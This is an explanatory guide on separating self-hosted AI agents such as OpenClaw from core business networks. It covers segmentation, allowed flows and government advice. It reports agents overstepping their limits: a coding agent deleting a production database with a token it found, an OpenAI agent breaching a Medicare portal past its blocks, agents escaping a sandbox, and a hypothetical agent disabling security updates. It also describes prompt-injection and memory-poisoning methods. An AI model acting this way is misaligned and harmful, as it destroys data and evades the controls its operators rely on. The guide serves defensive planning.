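# Keeping self-hosted AI agents off core business networks: logical and physical separation

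## What a self-hosted agent is and what it can reach on a company network

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can run commands, open files, browse the web and send messages. A self-hosted agent runs its control software on a machine that the user or organisation operates, such as an office laptop, a small computer under a desk or a rented server. The language model may run on the same machine, but an outside company usually hosts it.

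The control software runs on an ordinary computer, so the agent can initially reach whatever that computer can reach. On a company network, this may include the customer database and the backups. An organisation that wants to try such an agent has to decide whether and where to run it on its network, and how to keep it away from critical systems.

The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own hardware and talk to through chat apps such as Slack, WhatsApp and Telegram. Typical jobs include summarising an inbox, drafting documents and filling in web forms. It came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on 29 January (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*). A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after it. The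 foundation concedes that few organisations run always-on agents and that many IT departments ban them outright, according to *OpenClaw Enterprise*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator on the foundation's new edition for businesses.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee sends the agent a Slack message asking it to summarise last month's sales report.

The message goes first to the agent gateway, a program that runs continuously and holds the chat app connections, settings and login credentials. (It is not a router, which network engineers may also call a gateway.) A Slack adapter checks the sender against a list of permitted people, works out which conversation the message belongs to and puts it in a queue. On most chat channels, a stranger who writes to the agent directly gets a pairing code instead of an answer, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

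Next, the software assembles the text that the model will receive. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the main parts: standing instructions, descriptions of any add-ons, and background files from the agent's working folder. The software also includes the earlier conversation, then sends everything to the model, wherever the model runs.

A language model produces text and cannot open a file itself. When the task calls for the sales report, the model's output contains a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as a file to read or a command to run. The software checks that the details have the right form and runs the tool. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the code runs tools in two ways. File reads and web fetches happen inside the agent's own process. Shell commands, typed instructions that let a user do nearly anything on a computer, pass through the agent gateway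 to a separate execution process. That process compares the command with a list of permitted commands, checks whether a person must approve it, and runs it.

On a default installation, these checks stop very little. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that commands run on the agent gateway's own machine without anyone's approval, and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. That is reasonable for a hobbyist at home but much less so in an office, where the machine belongs to a network that many other people depend on.

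The tool's output goes back to the model as more text. The model may then make another tool call, and this repeats until it produces a final answer, which the agent gateway posts to Slack. One chat message can set off a long series of commands that nobody looks at, and the default time limit for a single attempt is 48 hours. The software also saves the conversation. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake or a planted instruction can remain in the saved conversation and affect later work, sometimes for a different user.

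### Files, network and other machines

By default, the agent can do on its machine whatever the person who installed it can do. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, explains that the agent inherits the rights of that person's user account. It can read any file the account can read, including the access keys that OpenClaw stores for its own use. The agent starts in a working folder but is not confined to it. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* warns that a command can reach a file anywhere else on the machine by giving its location. If the account has shared company drives attached, the agent can reach their contents too.

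According to the software company Red Hat, an agent on a laptop also inherits the laptop's full network access, so it can contact every service on the local network, probe internal systems and connect to any public address. Getting into a service, such as a database, normally requires a password, but the agent's user has probably saved passwords and left browser sessions logged in on the same machine. Some internal services require no password, because whoever set them up assumed that only colleagues could connect.

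An agent can also reach beyond its own machine. OpenClaw lets users pair other devices with the agent gateway, including phones, Macs and servers without a screen. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes how each of these "nodes" connects and offers commands. If someone puts the agent on an isolated machine and then pairs an office laptop that accepts shell commands, the agent can run commands on the laptop, using the laptop's network access.

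### Where the model runs

"Self-hosted" means that the user runs the control software, but not necessarily the model. OpenClaw keeps its settings, memory files and conversation records on the user's machine, but with a commercial model it sends every prompt to the provider. In the sales example, the report goes to the provider soon after the tool reads it, because the model needs the text to summarise it. IMDA warns that files and emails may be sent out this way without the user's knowledge.

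The alternative is to run a model on the organisation's own hardware, commonly with a program called Ollama. OpenClaw's *Ollama* describes three arrangements: local models only, cloud models only, or one Ollama machine that offers both. The mixed arrangement is worth checking closely in an audit, because the agent connects to a machine inside the building but the prompt may still be sent outside. Even with a fully local model, Slack or WhatsApp keeps a copy on its servers of each message sent through it.

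Where the model runs also limits how far a company can isolate the agent. An agent that depends on an externally hosted model needs internet access whenever it runs. A company can cut the agent off from the internet completely only if both the model and the channel people use to talk to the agent are local.

### Prompt injection and skills

Broad access is more of a concern because people other than the agent's owner can influence what it does. The model receives the employee's request, the web page a tool has fetched and the email it has to summarize all as text. Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to upload the contents of a folder to some address. The sender does not need permission to message the agent because, as OpenClaw's *Prompt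 injection* notes, the attack works through whatever the agent reads.

Some models resist prompt injection much better than others. The developers cite a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which an attack counted only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. Even the lower rate is one success in two hundred attempts, and an attacker can send two hundred emails for almost nothing. The developers also cite success rates above 80 per cent for human attackers who adapt to the particular defence they face. Anyone planning a network should probably assume that an injection will work sooner or later.

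Outsiders can also reach an agent through skills, which are add-ons that give it instructions or code for a particular task. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions, and users can download skills from a public registry, ClawHub. In OpenClaw's *Skills*, the developers advise users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and read them before use. But Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw loads a skill's text at the start of a session and gives it the same standing as the operator's own instructions. Researchers have found many malicious skills, and once a user has installed one, the attacker doesn't need to trick the model into accepting its instructions.

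### The network around the agent

Every device on a network has an address, such as 10.0.20.15, and data travels in small packets that carry the addresses of the sender and receiver. One computer often runs several services, so each packet also carries a port, a number that identifies the program it is meant for. Secure websites normally use port 443, and the common database program PostgreSQL uses 5432.

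The agent gateway in OpenClaw listens by default on port 18789 at the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. Other machines cannot connect to a gateway that listens only there, though the ready-made container images listen more widely. Listening only on 127.0.0.1 is a sensible default, but it does not limit where the agent itself can connect.

In an office, desk cables usually run to a switch, a box that passes packets between machines on the same network. A router connects one network to another, such as the office network to the internet. A firewall checks traffic against a list of rules and blocks what they forbid. Many offices use a single box as both router and firewall.

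A firewall can block only the traffic that passes through it. Two computers on the same switch and the same network exchange packets directly, and an ordinary switch does not restrict which computers can communicate. A firewall between the company and the internet therefore will not stop an agent on an office computer from contacting a file server on the same network.

To put a firewall between machines, the organisation has to divide the network. The usual tool is a virtual network, or VLAN, a setting that makes one switch behave like several. An administrator might assign sockets 1 to 20 to the office and sockets 21 to 24 to test machines. Packets can then travel between the two groups only through a router or firewall. A segment is a part of the network whose traffic to other parts passes through a point where the organisation can block it. Creating a segment does not block any traffic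 until someone writes the blocking rules.

Software can divide a single computer in a similar way. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, with its own operating system, that runs inside a real one. A container gives a program its own view of the files and the network. It is lighter than a virtual machine but a weaker barrier, because it shares the core of the operating system, the kernel, with everything else on the machine. OpenClaw can run its tools in a container that has no network access by default. However, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, this feature is off until someone turns it on, and the agent gateway stays outside the container even then.

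These barriers matter because of lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others inside the same organisation. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent list every machine that answers on the local network. One is an old staff wiki with no login, and a page on it contains the password for the file server. A script on the file server contains the key to the backups. Each step uses an ordinary connection between two machines inside the building, so none of the traffic crosses the firewall at the internet connection.

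### Core systems and the intranet

Core systems are those whose loss, leak or alteration would seriously harm the organisation. They include production databases, payment systems, backups and identity servers, which check everyone's logins and can therefore give access to most other systems. The intranet is broader and includes the organisation's internal network and the services that only its members should reach, such as the staff wiki, shared drives, printers and internal dashboards.

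Printers and wikis are rarely core systems, but as the wiki example shows, an agent can use a minor intranet service to reach one. Blocking the agent from the payment server is therefore not enough if it can still reach the rest of the intranet. Some core systems are also outside the building. If payroll runs at a cloud provider, an agent with a valid payroll login can reach it from any internet connection, however the company's own network is arranged.

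### Logical and physical separation

A company can separate an agent from core systems logically, on shared equipment whose settings could join the two sides, or physically, with no such equipment in common.

Separation is logical when configuration or software enforces it on equipment that both sides use. A VLAN is the standard example, since the same switch carries both sides' traffic and an administrator can merge them by changing a number. A virtual machine on a company server is another. Logical separation can be strong, but it lasts only as long as the settings are right and the software that applies them has no exploitable flaw.

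The separation is physical if the two sides share no computer, switch or cable, so that no two-way network path exists between them. Changing settings cannot connect them. Somebody would have to plug in a cable or add a wireless link.

People often buy a separate small computer for the agent and regard the matter as settled. The purchase does achieve something, because the agent no longer shares a disk, a user account or saved passwords with anyone's work. If the new computer then goes into a free socket on the office switch, though, it is physically separate as a machine and not separate at all as a network. It can contact the same servers as the laptop it replaced. The machine and the network need separate answers:

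| Where the agent runs | Shares a computer with company work? | Shares network equipment? | Separation from the office network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on an employee's laptop | Yes | Yes | None |
| Virtual machine on a company server, in its own VLAN behind a firewall | Yes | Yes | Logical |
| Dedicated computer on the office switch, same network as everyone else | No | Yes | None |
| Dedicated computer on the office switch, in its own VLAN behind a firewall | No | Yes | Logical |
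| Dedicated computer on its own switch, with a local model and no link to the office or the internet | No | No | Physical |

In a common variant of the last row, the dedicated computer has its own internet line, such as a mobile router, so that the agent can use an outside model. The agent then has no direct path into the office network, but it can still contact the company's public website, remote-access login page and cloud services, as any outsider can. If it has an employee's password, it may be able to log in to them.

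## Deciding whether an agent may run near core systems

An agent on the intranet can cause harm in three ways. An attacker can exploit a flaw in its software, hostile text or a malicious skill can direct it, or the agent can exceed its task without anyone prompting it to. Separating the agent from core systems limits the damage in each case, but it helps less when the harm can occur without crossing the company's network, which is quite common.

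### An attacker exploits the software

OpenClaw began as a hobby project, and IMDA describes it as experimental software that had no extensive security testing before its release. On 12 March 2026, China's state research centre for industrial information security warned of more than 80 known flaws in it (Huanqiu, *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报*, 2026, in Chinese). By late April, according to IMDA, over 400 were listed on OpenCVE, a service that tracks CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. More than 100 were rated high severity. More than 10 were rated critical, which means that a stranger could easily take full control of the system remotely.

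The number of known flaws in a program rises as more people look for them, and a great many people have looked at OpenClaw. Its developers have also fixed many of these flaws, so the count matters most to anyone running an outdated version.

More recent findings are less alarming, though new flaws still appear. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), dated 21 September, summarizes a review by the security firm Trail of Bits. The reviewers confirmed 24 flaws, two of them high severity and none critical, and the developers have fixed all those that needed action. Permissions repeatedly failed to carry over correctly through requests with several steps. The reviewers also found that such software must recheck permissions during long tasks, so that withdrawing access stops work already under way. On 26 September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) recorded another high-severity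 flaw, a missing permission check in OpenClaw's Slack component.

The agent gateway's default address, 127.0.0.1, blocks connections from other machines but not from a web browser on the same machine. Researchers at the security company Oasis found that when a victim visited a malicious website, a script on the site could connect to the gateway through the browser, guess the password by brute force and register as a trusted device, with no other action by the victim. The attacker could then control the agent, read its settings and logs, and list the devices connected to it. According to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*, the developers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours.

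In the other case, The Hacker News' *Researcher Details WhatsApp-to-Host Attack Chain Using Three OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) describes three flaws, reported by the researcher Chinmohan Nayak, that could let a WhatsApp message from outside lead to code running on the agent's own machine. One flaw concerned the container that is supposed to confine the agent's tools. OpenClaw refused to share certain folders of secret keys with the container, but it allowed someone to share the larger folder that held them. Depending on the folder, a program inside the container could read every user's keys or take over the whole machine, so a company that relied on the container for separation would have been less protected than it thought. The developers fixed all three flaws in version 2026.6.6 and said that the practical effect depended on how the operator had set up the software.

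Attackers can sometimes exploit bad configuration instead of a software flaw. In February 2026, the security company SecurityScorecard warned of tens of thousands of badly configured OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet could contact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. A firewall that refuses incoming connections from the internet removes this exposure.

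If an attacker takes over an agent in its own network segment, correct firewall rules stop the attacker from connecting to the payment database or the backups. If the agent is on a physically separate network, there is no path to those systems. But the attacker still controls the agent's machine and can read every file and access key on it, attack other machines in the same segment, and use any connection the rules allow. A stolen key for a cloud service also works from the attacker's own computer, which the company's firewall does not cover.

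### Hostile text or a malicious skill directs the agent

An attacker who plants instructions does not need a flaw in the code, so software updates do not prevent this attack. Malicious skills were already common a few months after OpenClaw's release. Koi Security's scans of the ClawHub registry, cited by IMDA, found 341 malicious skills on 1 February 2026 and 824 on 16 February, though more thorough scanning may explain part of the rise. The security company Trend Micro found password-stealing software for Macs inside supposed YouTube downloaders, cryptocurrency trackers and Google Workspace tools, which are ordinary enough to attract office workers.

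Planted text can also take effect after a delay. In an example from IMDA, two instructions reach the agent's long-term memory at different times. One is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the other is to export any such collection to an outside backup location. Each looks like routine office work. When someone later asks for a financial report, the agent follows both instructions and sends the company's figures out.

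Network separation works well against instructions that need a forbidden connection. If hostile text directs the agent to log in to the payroll database and no path to it exists, the attempt fails however convincing the text was. Limits on outgoing traffic help in the same way. An attacker who has misled the agent still has to get the data out, and a request fails if its address is not on the list of permitted destinations. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Jason Clinton (2026), deputy head of information security at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls such a list the strongest control against prompt injection.

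This protection is weaker when a permitted destination accepts uploads from anyone. An attacker can receive stolen data through a chat service or file-sharing site just as well as on their own server. IMDA also warns that OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel it is connected to, and the firewall will pass those instructions because the company allows Slack.

Separating an agent from the core network does not make its work trustworthy. An agent that has read a page containing malicious instructions can put a false bank account number into a draft invoice. If an employee copies the draft into the payment system, the money can go to the wrong account even if no cable connects the two networks.

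### The agent exceeds its task unprompted

Agents sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes an agent whose job is to maximise a system's uptime, and which switches off security updates because they require restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate issued this guidance in May 2026 jointly with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

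That example is hypothetical, but Clinton reports a real one that ended harmlessly. Anthropic had an agent that helped with security incidents. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a document, and it took in no text from outsiders. In November 2025 the company switched the agent's model from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent that could write code for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

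This case weakens Clinton's rule in the same article that an agent which reads no untrusted content carries almost no agent-specific risk. This agent read only trusted content and still did something its operators had not planned. It could also reach beyond its own tools by messaging an agent with different ones. Anyone who draws a boundary around an agent has to include the other agents it can contact and expect a new model to use connections the old one did not.

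### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used to test changes.

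The database ran on Railway, a cloud provider, whose account of the incident is Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a long password for programs, on the user's machine and sent Railway's servers a request to delete the storage volume that held the production data. Nobody had told it to delete a database; it treated deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Railway's servers deleted the volume at once, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

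PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the volume's backups. Railway recovered all the data, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests from programs too. Crane and Railway each had an interest in how the incident was portrayed, but their accounts are consistent on the speed of the deletion and the missing safeguard.

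Cursor ran on the developer's machine, so it was a self-hosted agent. Separating that machine from the office network would not have prevented the deletion, because the database was outside the building and the agent reached it over the internet with a valid token. Keeping production tokens off the agent's disk, limiting its token to the staging project, or blocking connections to Railway's control address would have stopped it.

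Michael Vallas, of the security company Goldilock Secure, takes PocketOS as evidence that software limits alone cannot contain agents and that companies need physical disconnection. Goldilock sells products for physical disconnection. The case supports only part of his argument. Unplugging the office network would not have helped unless it also cut off the internet. His point about backups is stronger, because an agent that can reach the backup through the same account as the original can threaten both with one request.

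### The Medicare portal breach

The other incident involved an OpenAI agent and a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was not self-hosted. OpenAI ran it during an internal evaluation, and it reached the website from the public internet, so the incident is not direct evidence of how an agent behaves on its owner's intranet.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June 2026, it tried to get non-public data from a different health agency and failed. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read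 parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

The damage was small, certainly in part because the portal held only aggregated figures rather than sensitive records. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a standalone system, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the network. It is less clear whether the portal's separation from other systems also limited the harm, since there is no sign that the agent tried to go further.

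Albanese said that the site's blocks had in effect refused the agent access and that it had found a way around them. An access-denied message on an internal web page is therefore poor protection if the server has a flaw and the agent can keep sending it requests. A firewall that blocks all contact between the agent and the server also keeps the agent from reaching flaws that nobody has found yet.

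The breach shows how little an organisation can rely on detecting an intrusion itself. The government's own systems had not detected it. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and the company emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach occurred. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

Separating an agent from the company's intranet also doesn't protect anyone else's systems. An agent on an isolated machine with an open internet connection could do to a stranger's website what this one did to the Medicare portal. Software boundaries around an agent can also fail. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that in July OpenAI admitted its agents had escaped from a sandbox, a confined test environment, and breached a production environment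 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What the authorities advise

Government bodies in several countries have issued advice on OpenClaw or on agents generally. They broadly agree that agents should not run on critical systems, but they differ in how specifically they tell administrators what to build.

The Chinese industry ministry's vulnerability-sharing platform, NVDB, gave the most specific network advice on 11 March 2026. Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) carries the full Chinese text, a list of six dos and six don'ts for OpenClaw, known in China as the "lobster". For office use, NVDB advises companies to put the agent in its own network segment, isolated from key production environments, to ban unapproved agents from internal networks, and to prohibit unnecessary access across segments, devices and systems. For software development, it prefers a virtual machine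 or sandbox and advises against running the agent directly in production. For financial trading, it asks for "network isolation" without specifying the kind.

A day later, China's industrial security centre published advice for factories. It was worried that an agent on an operator's workstation might send wrong commands, stop a production line or damage equipment. According to Huanqiu's text, the centre advised factories to place OpenClaw in a separate, isolated zone and never connect it directly to industrial control networks. Staff who need remote access should use a company VPN (an encrypted connection into the network), a comparable access service or an intermediate machine. The advice does not require physical separation, because it rules out only direct connections and could still allow a link through an intermediate server.

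On 22 March China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published joint guidelines for individuals, enterprises, cloud providers and developers. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, reports that the guidelines advise individuals to run the agent on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container, and to keep it off everyday work computers. This advice does not specify which network the machine should join, and Cui's article does not describe the advice to enterprises.

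On 14 May, Singapore's IMDA advised organisations not to use the open-source form of OpenClaw in mission-critical environments and to run it on a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance. It cautioned that a container or virtual machine may not isolate the agent well enough without further measures, and mentioned network segmentation only in a footnote, as an option for more advanced setups. Two weeks later, the country's Cyber Security Agency condensed this guidance into its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). The advisory's list for organisations repeats the warning about mission-critical systems and the advice to route outgoing requests through a controlling proxy, but omits the advice to use a dedicated device and does not mention network segmentation.

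The Five Eyes agencies set the strictest limit on agent use, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. For networks, they recommend isolation, segmentation and "enclaves" in which agents cannot alter the logs, but they do not specify how to implement these measures. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the Australian agency's July 2026 advice on agents in cyber defence also includes isolating them and refers readers to the joint Five Eyes guidance for details.

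| Issued by | Date in 2026 | What to keep the agent away from | Means of separation it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVDB (China) | 11 March | Key production environments; unapproved agents may not use internal networks at all | Own network segment; virtual machine or sandbox for development | How to enforce the segment |
| Industrial security centre (China) | 12 March | Industrial control networks | Isolated zone with no direct connection; controlled remote access | Shared equipment and indirect links |
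| CNCERT and partner (China), advice to individuals | 22 March | Everyday work computers | Dedicated device, virtual machine or container | Which network the machine joins |
| IMDA (Singapore) | 14 May | Mission-critical environments; main work devices | Dedicated device or separate cloud instance; outbound proxy | Segmentation, an option for advanced setups |
| CSA (Singapore), advice to organisations | 28 May | Mission-critical environments; systems with sensitive data | Outbound proxy | Separate machines and segments |
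| Five Eyes agencies | May | Sensitive data, critical systems and any task that is not low-risk | Segmentation and enclaves, in general terms | Whether to use software or hardware |

NVDB's text is the easiest to turn into firewall rules, while the Five Eyes guidance is more useful for deciding which tasks to allow. None of the advice in the table requires separate switches and cabling, so an organisation that wants physical separation will have to justify it based on its own risks.

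### Objections to separation

Isolation can take away much of what makes an agent useful. For example, an agent can't sort a mailbox without access to it. Robert Barton, an engineer at Cisco, told IT Brew in March 2026 that his team had urged strict segmentation for years, but that AI tools need flexibility and often depend on models in the cloud, which is hard to reconcile with putting everything in a sandbox. IMDA acknowledges in general terms that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, and that this access brings the risk.

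Separation does make an agent less useful, but how much depends on the task. Summarising public documents or writing test code needs no company data. Other jobs need a single connection. Clinton's incident agent would have been worthless without the production logs, but read-only access was enough for it to do useful work. A segment with one or two permitted connections can support that kind of job, and a cloud model is one more permitted destination. Barton's difficulty remains for a physically separate network with no internet connection, where the agent has to make do with a local model.

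Some tasks need both sensitive data and access to the open internet. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, told IT Brew that nobody can guarantee an AI with both will keep the data confidential, so companies have to create conditions that prevent a leak. Keeping an agent safe makes it less useful for these tasks, and it seems better to admit this than to add connections until the boundary gives little protection.

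The other common objection is that bans drive staff to install agents secretly. Clinton makes this argument, adding that the security team cannot monitor hidden agents and usually cannot switch them off, and that people bypass security when official approval is slow. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when companies approve them. Clinton argues from experience and offers no measurements. Infosecurity Magazine reported concern about undocumented OpenClaw use in companies as early as February 2026, but that does not show that bans caused it.

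Even so, the mechanism is plausible, and an unapproved agent is riskier than an approved one because it probably runs on an office laptop with the employee's own passwords, which separation is meant to prevent. NVDB's wording bans unapproved agents but leaves room for approved ones. A company can keep agents off office machines and still offer a closed test environment, which is a network segment or separate network with no core systems, real credentials or connections that aren't on an approved list. If staff can get access within a day or two, they have less reason to install an agent themselves. Core systems still need their own protection, because some staff will install one anyway.

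### Deciding case by case

An organisation can decide most cases by asking how sensitive the data is, what the agent can do, and whether those actions can be reversed.

Sensitivity covers everything the agent could read, including saved passwords and any shared drives attached to the machine. The agent's ability to act includes every service it could find a key for and every other agent it could message. PocketOS would have passed a check of the assigned task, which concerned only staging, but failed a check of what the token on the disk could do.

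Whether an action is reversible depends on the route as well as the action. At Railway, deleting a volume was reversible through the website but not through the programming interface, which the agent used. An action therefore counts as reversible only if someone has restored the data after the same kind of request the agent would make. Speed matters too. Clinton cites a survey in which organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident caused by an insider, while the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A leak is never reversible, so permission to read customer records should be classed as dangerous even if the agent can't change them.

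If several rows of the table apply, the strictest one decides. The agent that summarises last month's sales report fits the second row if it works from a copy that contains no customer names. If someone gives it a login to the live sales database to avoid copying the report, it can read customer records and moves to the fourth row. The Five Eyes advice would exclude that use altogether, so an organisation that follows the advice should treat the fourth row as a prohibition.

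| Data the agent can read | What it can do | Can the organisation reverse it? | Where it may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or invented | Read and draft | Yes | Closed test environment |
| Copies of internal, non-sensitive files | Read and draft | Mostly; a leak would cause little harm | Closed test environment, with a person checking the results |
| Live internal, non-sensitive records | Change records in one service | Yes, and staff have practised restoring them | Its own segment with one permitted connection to that service, after a trial on copies |
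| Customer records, salaries or other sensitive data | Read, even without changing anything | No, because a leak is permanent | Away from core systems, with redacted data; real data only on a physically separate network with a local model |
| Any | Pay, delete, change logins or control machinery | No, or not in time | No connection to the system concerned; the agent drafts, and a person carries out the step from another machine |

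## Listing the agent's connections and drawing the boundary

Before choosing equipment, an organisation should list the connections the agent needs and everything the agent's machine can reach today. Separation has to remove the machine's access to anything the agent does not need. The US National Security Agency's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) also starts with an accurate inventory of data flows.

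### The connections an agent needs

An allowed flow is one permitted connection, described by its source, destination, port, direction and purpose. Direction means which side opens the connection, because data moves both ways once it is open.

For the agent that summarises last month's sales report, using an outside model, the list might look like this:

| Purpose | Opened by | Destination | Port |
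|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Agent's machine | Model provider | 443 |
| Chat channel | Agent's machine | Slack | 443 |
| Package source, for updates and add-ons | Agent's machine | Public package registry | 443 |
| Tools | Agent's machine | Server with copies of the sales reports | 443 |
| Logs | Agent's machine | Log server | 6514 |
| Administration | One administrator's computer | Agent's machine | 22 |

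NVIDIA's *Network Policies* contains a real list of this kind for NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a restricted environment. By default, the agent can contact a model service, the ClawHub registry, OpenClaw's own websites and the npm package registry. Each entry specifies the address, the port and the programs that may use the connection. Some also limit the type of request. For example, the agent can read OpenClaw's documentation site but not send anything to it. Chat services and the code-sharing site GitHub stay blocked until the operator adds them. An earlier version of the list allowed GitHub and Telegram by default, so a company that relies on a supplier's list should recheck it after each update.

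For a system already in use, *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), suggests drafting the list from recorded traffic. The organisation can then run the new rules in a permissive mode, which reports violations without blocking them, to find connections the draft missed. This suits ordinary software, which tends to contact the same few places, but an agent's traffic depends on what people ask and what it reads. The record may therefore include a site that a planted instruction sent the agent to, so any connection without a known purpose should come off the list. Because permissive mode blocks nothing, the trial should take place in a closed test environment with invented data.

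The agent's connections should be recorded on the network, not inside the agent. OpenClaw has a setting that sends its web requests through a proxy, but its *Network proxy* warns that other programs the agent starts may bypass the proxy. Connections to the chat system IRC always bypass it. A list based only on the proxy's log would miss these connections.

### What the machine can reach today

Suppose the agent's computer is on a flat office network, one where nothing blocks traffic between machines. The network has 300 other machines, each with four services that accept connections, perhaps file sharing, printing, remote login and an internal web page. The agent can try to use 300 × 4 = 1,200 services.

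An administrator can find most of the machines the agent can reach by running a port scanner on the agent's machine. The scanner tries each port at each address and records which ones respond. It misses machines that are switched off, so the administrator should compare the results with the router's record of the addresses it has assigned.

A rule that limits only ports can leave many of these services open. Red Hat recommends permitting only the specific services an agent requires, but its sample rule lets the agent connect to port 53, for name lookup, and port 443 at any address. If each of the 300 machines serves its web page on port 443, the agent can reach all 300. NemoClaw's "Personal" setting has a similar effect because it opens ports 80 and 443 on both public addresses and the private addresses that office networks use. NVIDIA recommends that setting only for trusted personal work.

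### Direct and indirect reach

Drawing the network as a graph helps show what an attacker could do after taking over one of the machines, which a list of services does not. The graph has a node for each machine and an arrow from machine A to machine B if a program on A can connect to B. An arrow from A to B also belongs wherever B carries out instructions from A, even if B opens the connection. For example, many office computers regularly fetch new settings from a central server and apply whatever they receive.

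The agent's direct reach is every service its own machine can connect to. Its indirect reach is everything obtainable by following arrows from machines the agent could take over. An administrator can work out both with a simple search:

1. Start a list of controlled machines, with only the agent's machine on it.
2. For every machine on the list, write down each service it can connect to and each machine that carries out its instructions.
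3. Decide which of those machines the agent could take over, through a known flaw, a missing or weak password, or a login saved on a machine it already controls.
4. Add them to the list and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when a round adds no new machine, and check whether any core system appears in the notes from step 2.

*An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026) automates a search like this and applies it to a Siemens design for water treatment plants. At each machine, the program also checks whether a flaw there would give the attacker fuller control. One path it found runs from a controller at one remote station, through a vulnerable router, to a controller at another station. Routers and firewalls belong on the graph as nodes because an attacker who takes one over can cross the boundary it enforces.

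Deciding what the agent could take over is the difficult part, since nobody knows every flaw in 300 machines. For systems that handle payment cards, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) recommends assuming that everything is in scope until verified otherwise. It also treats a system as connected even if it can reach the card data only through another machine. The same assumptions seem right for an agent, so a machine goes on the list unless the administrator can say why it is safe from takeover.

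### The same agent with three allowed flows

The company now moves the agent's machine into its own segment, behind a firewall that permits three flows, each to one service on one of the 300 machines:

- An outbound proxy, a server that forwards the agent's requests to the model, Slack and the package registry and refuses all other destinations.
- The log server.
- The company's login server, so that administrators can sign in to the agent's machine with their usual accounts.

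Staff bring in the sales reports by hand, and administrators use the machine's own keyboard, so neither job needs a network flow. The agent can now reach three services directly, down from 1,200.

In the worst case, the agent can take over all three servers. The firewall lets the proxy connect only to the internet, so an attacker who controls the proxy gains unrestricted internet access but cannot reach any office machine. The log server opens no connections, and no other machine takes instructions from it. The login server, however, determines who may sign in to the other 299 machines and with what rights. An attacker who controls it can create an administrator account that works on all of them. That puts all 1,200 services within reach again, including those on the customer database and the backups.

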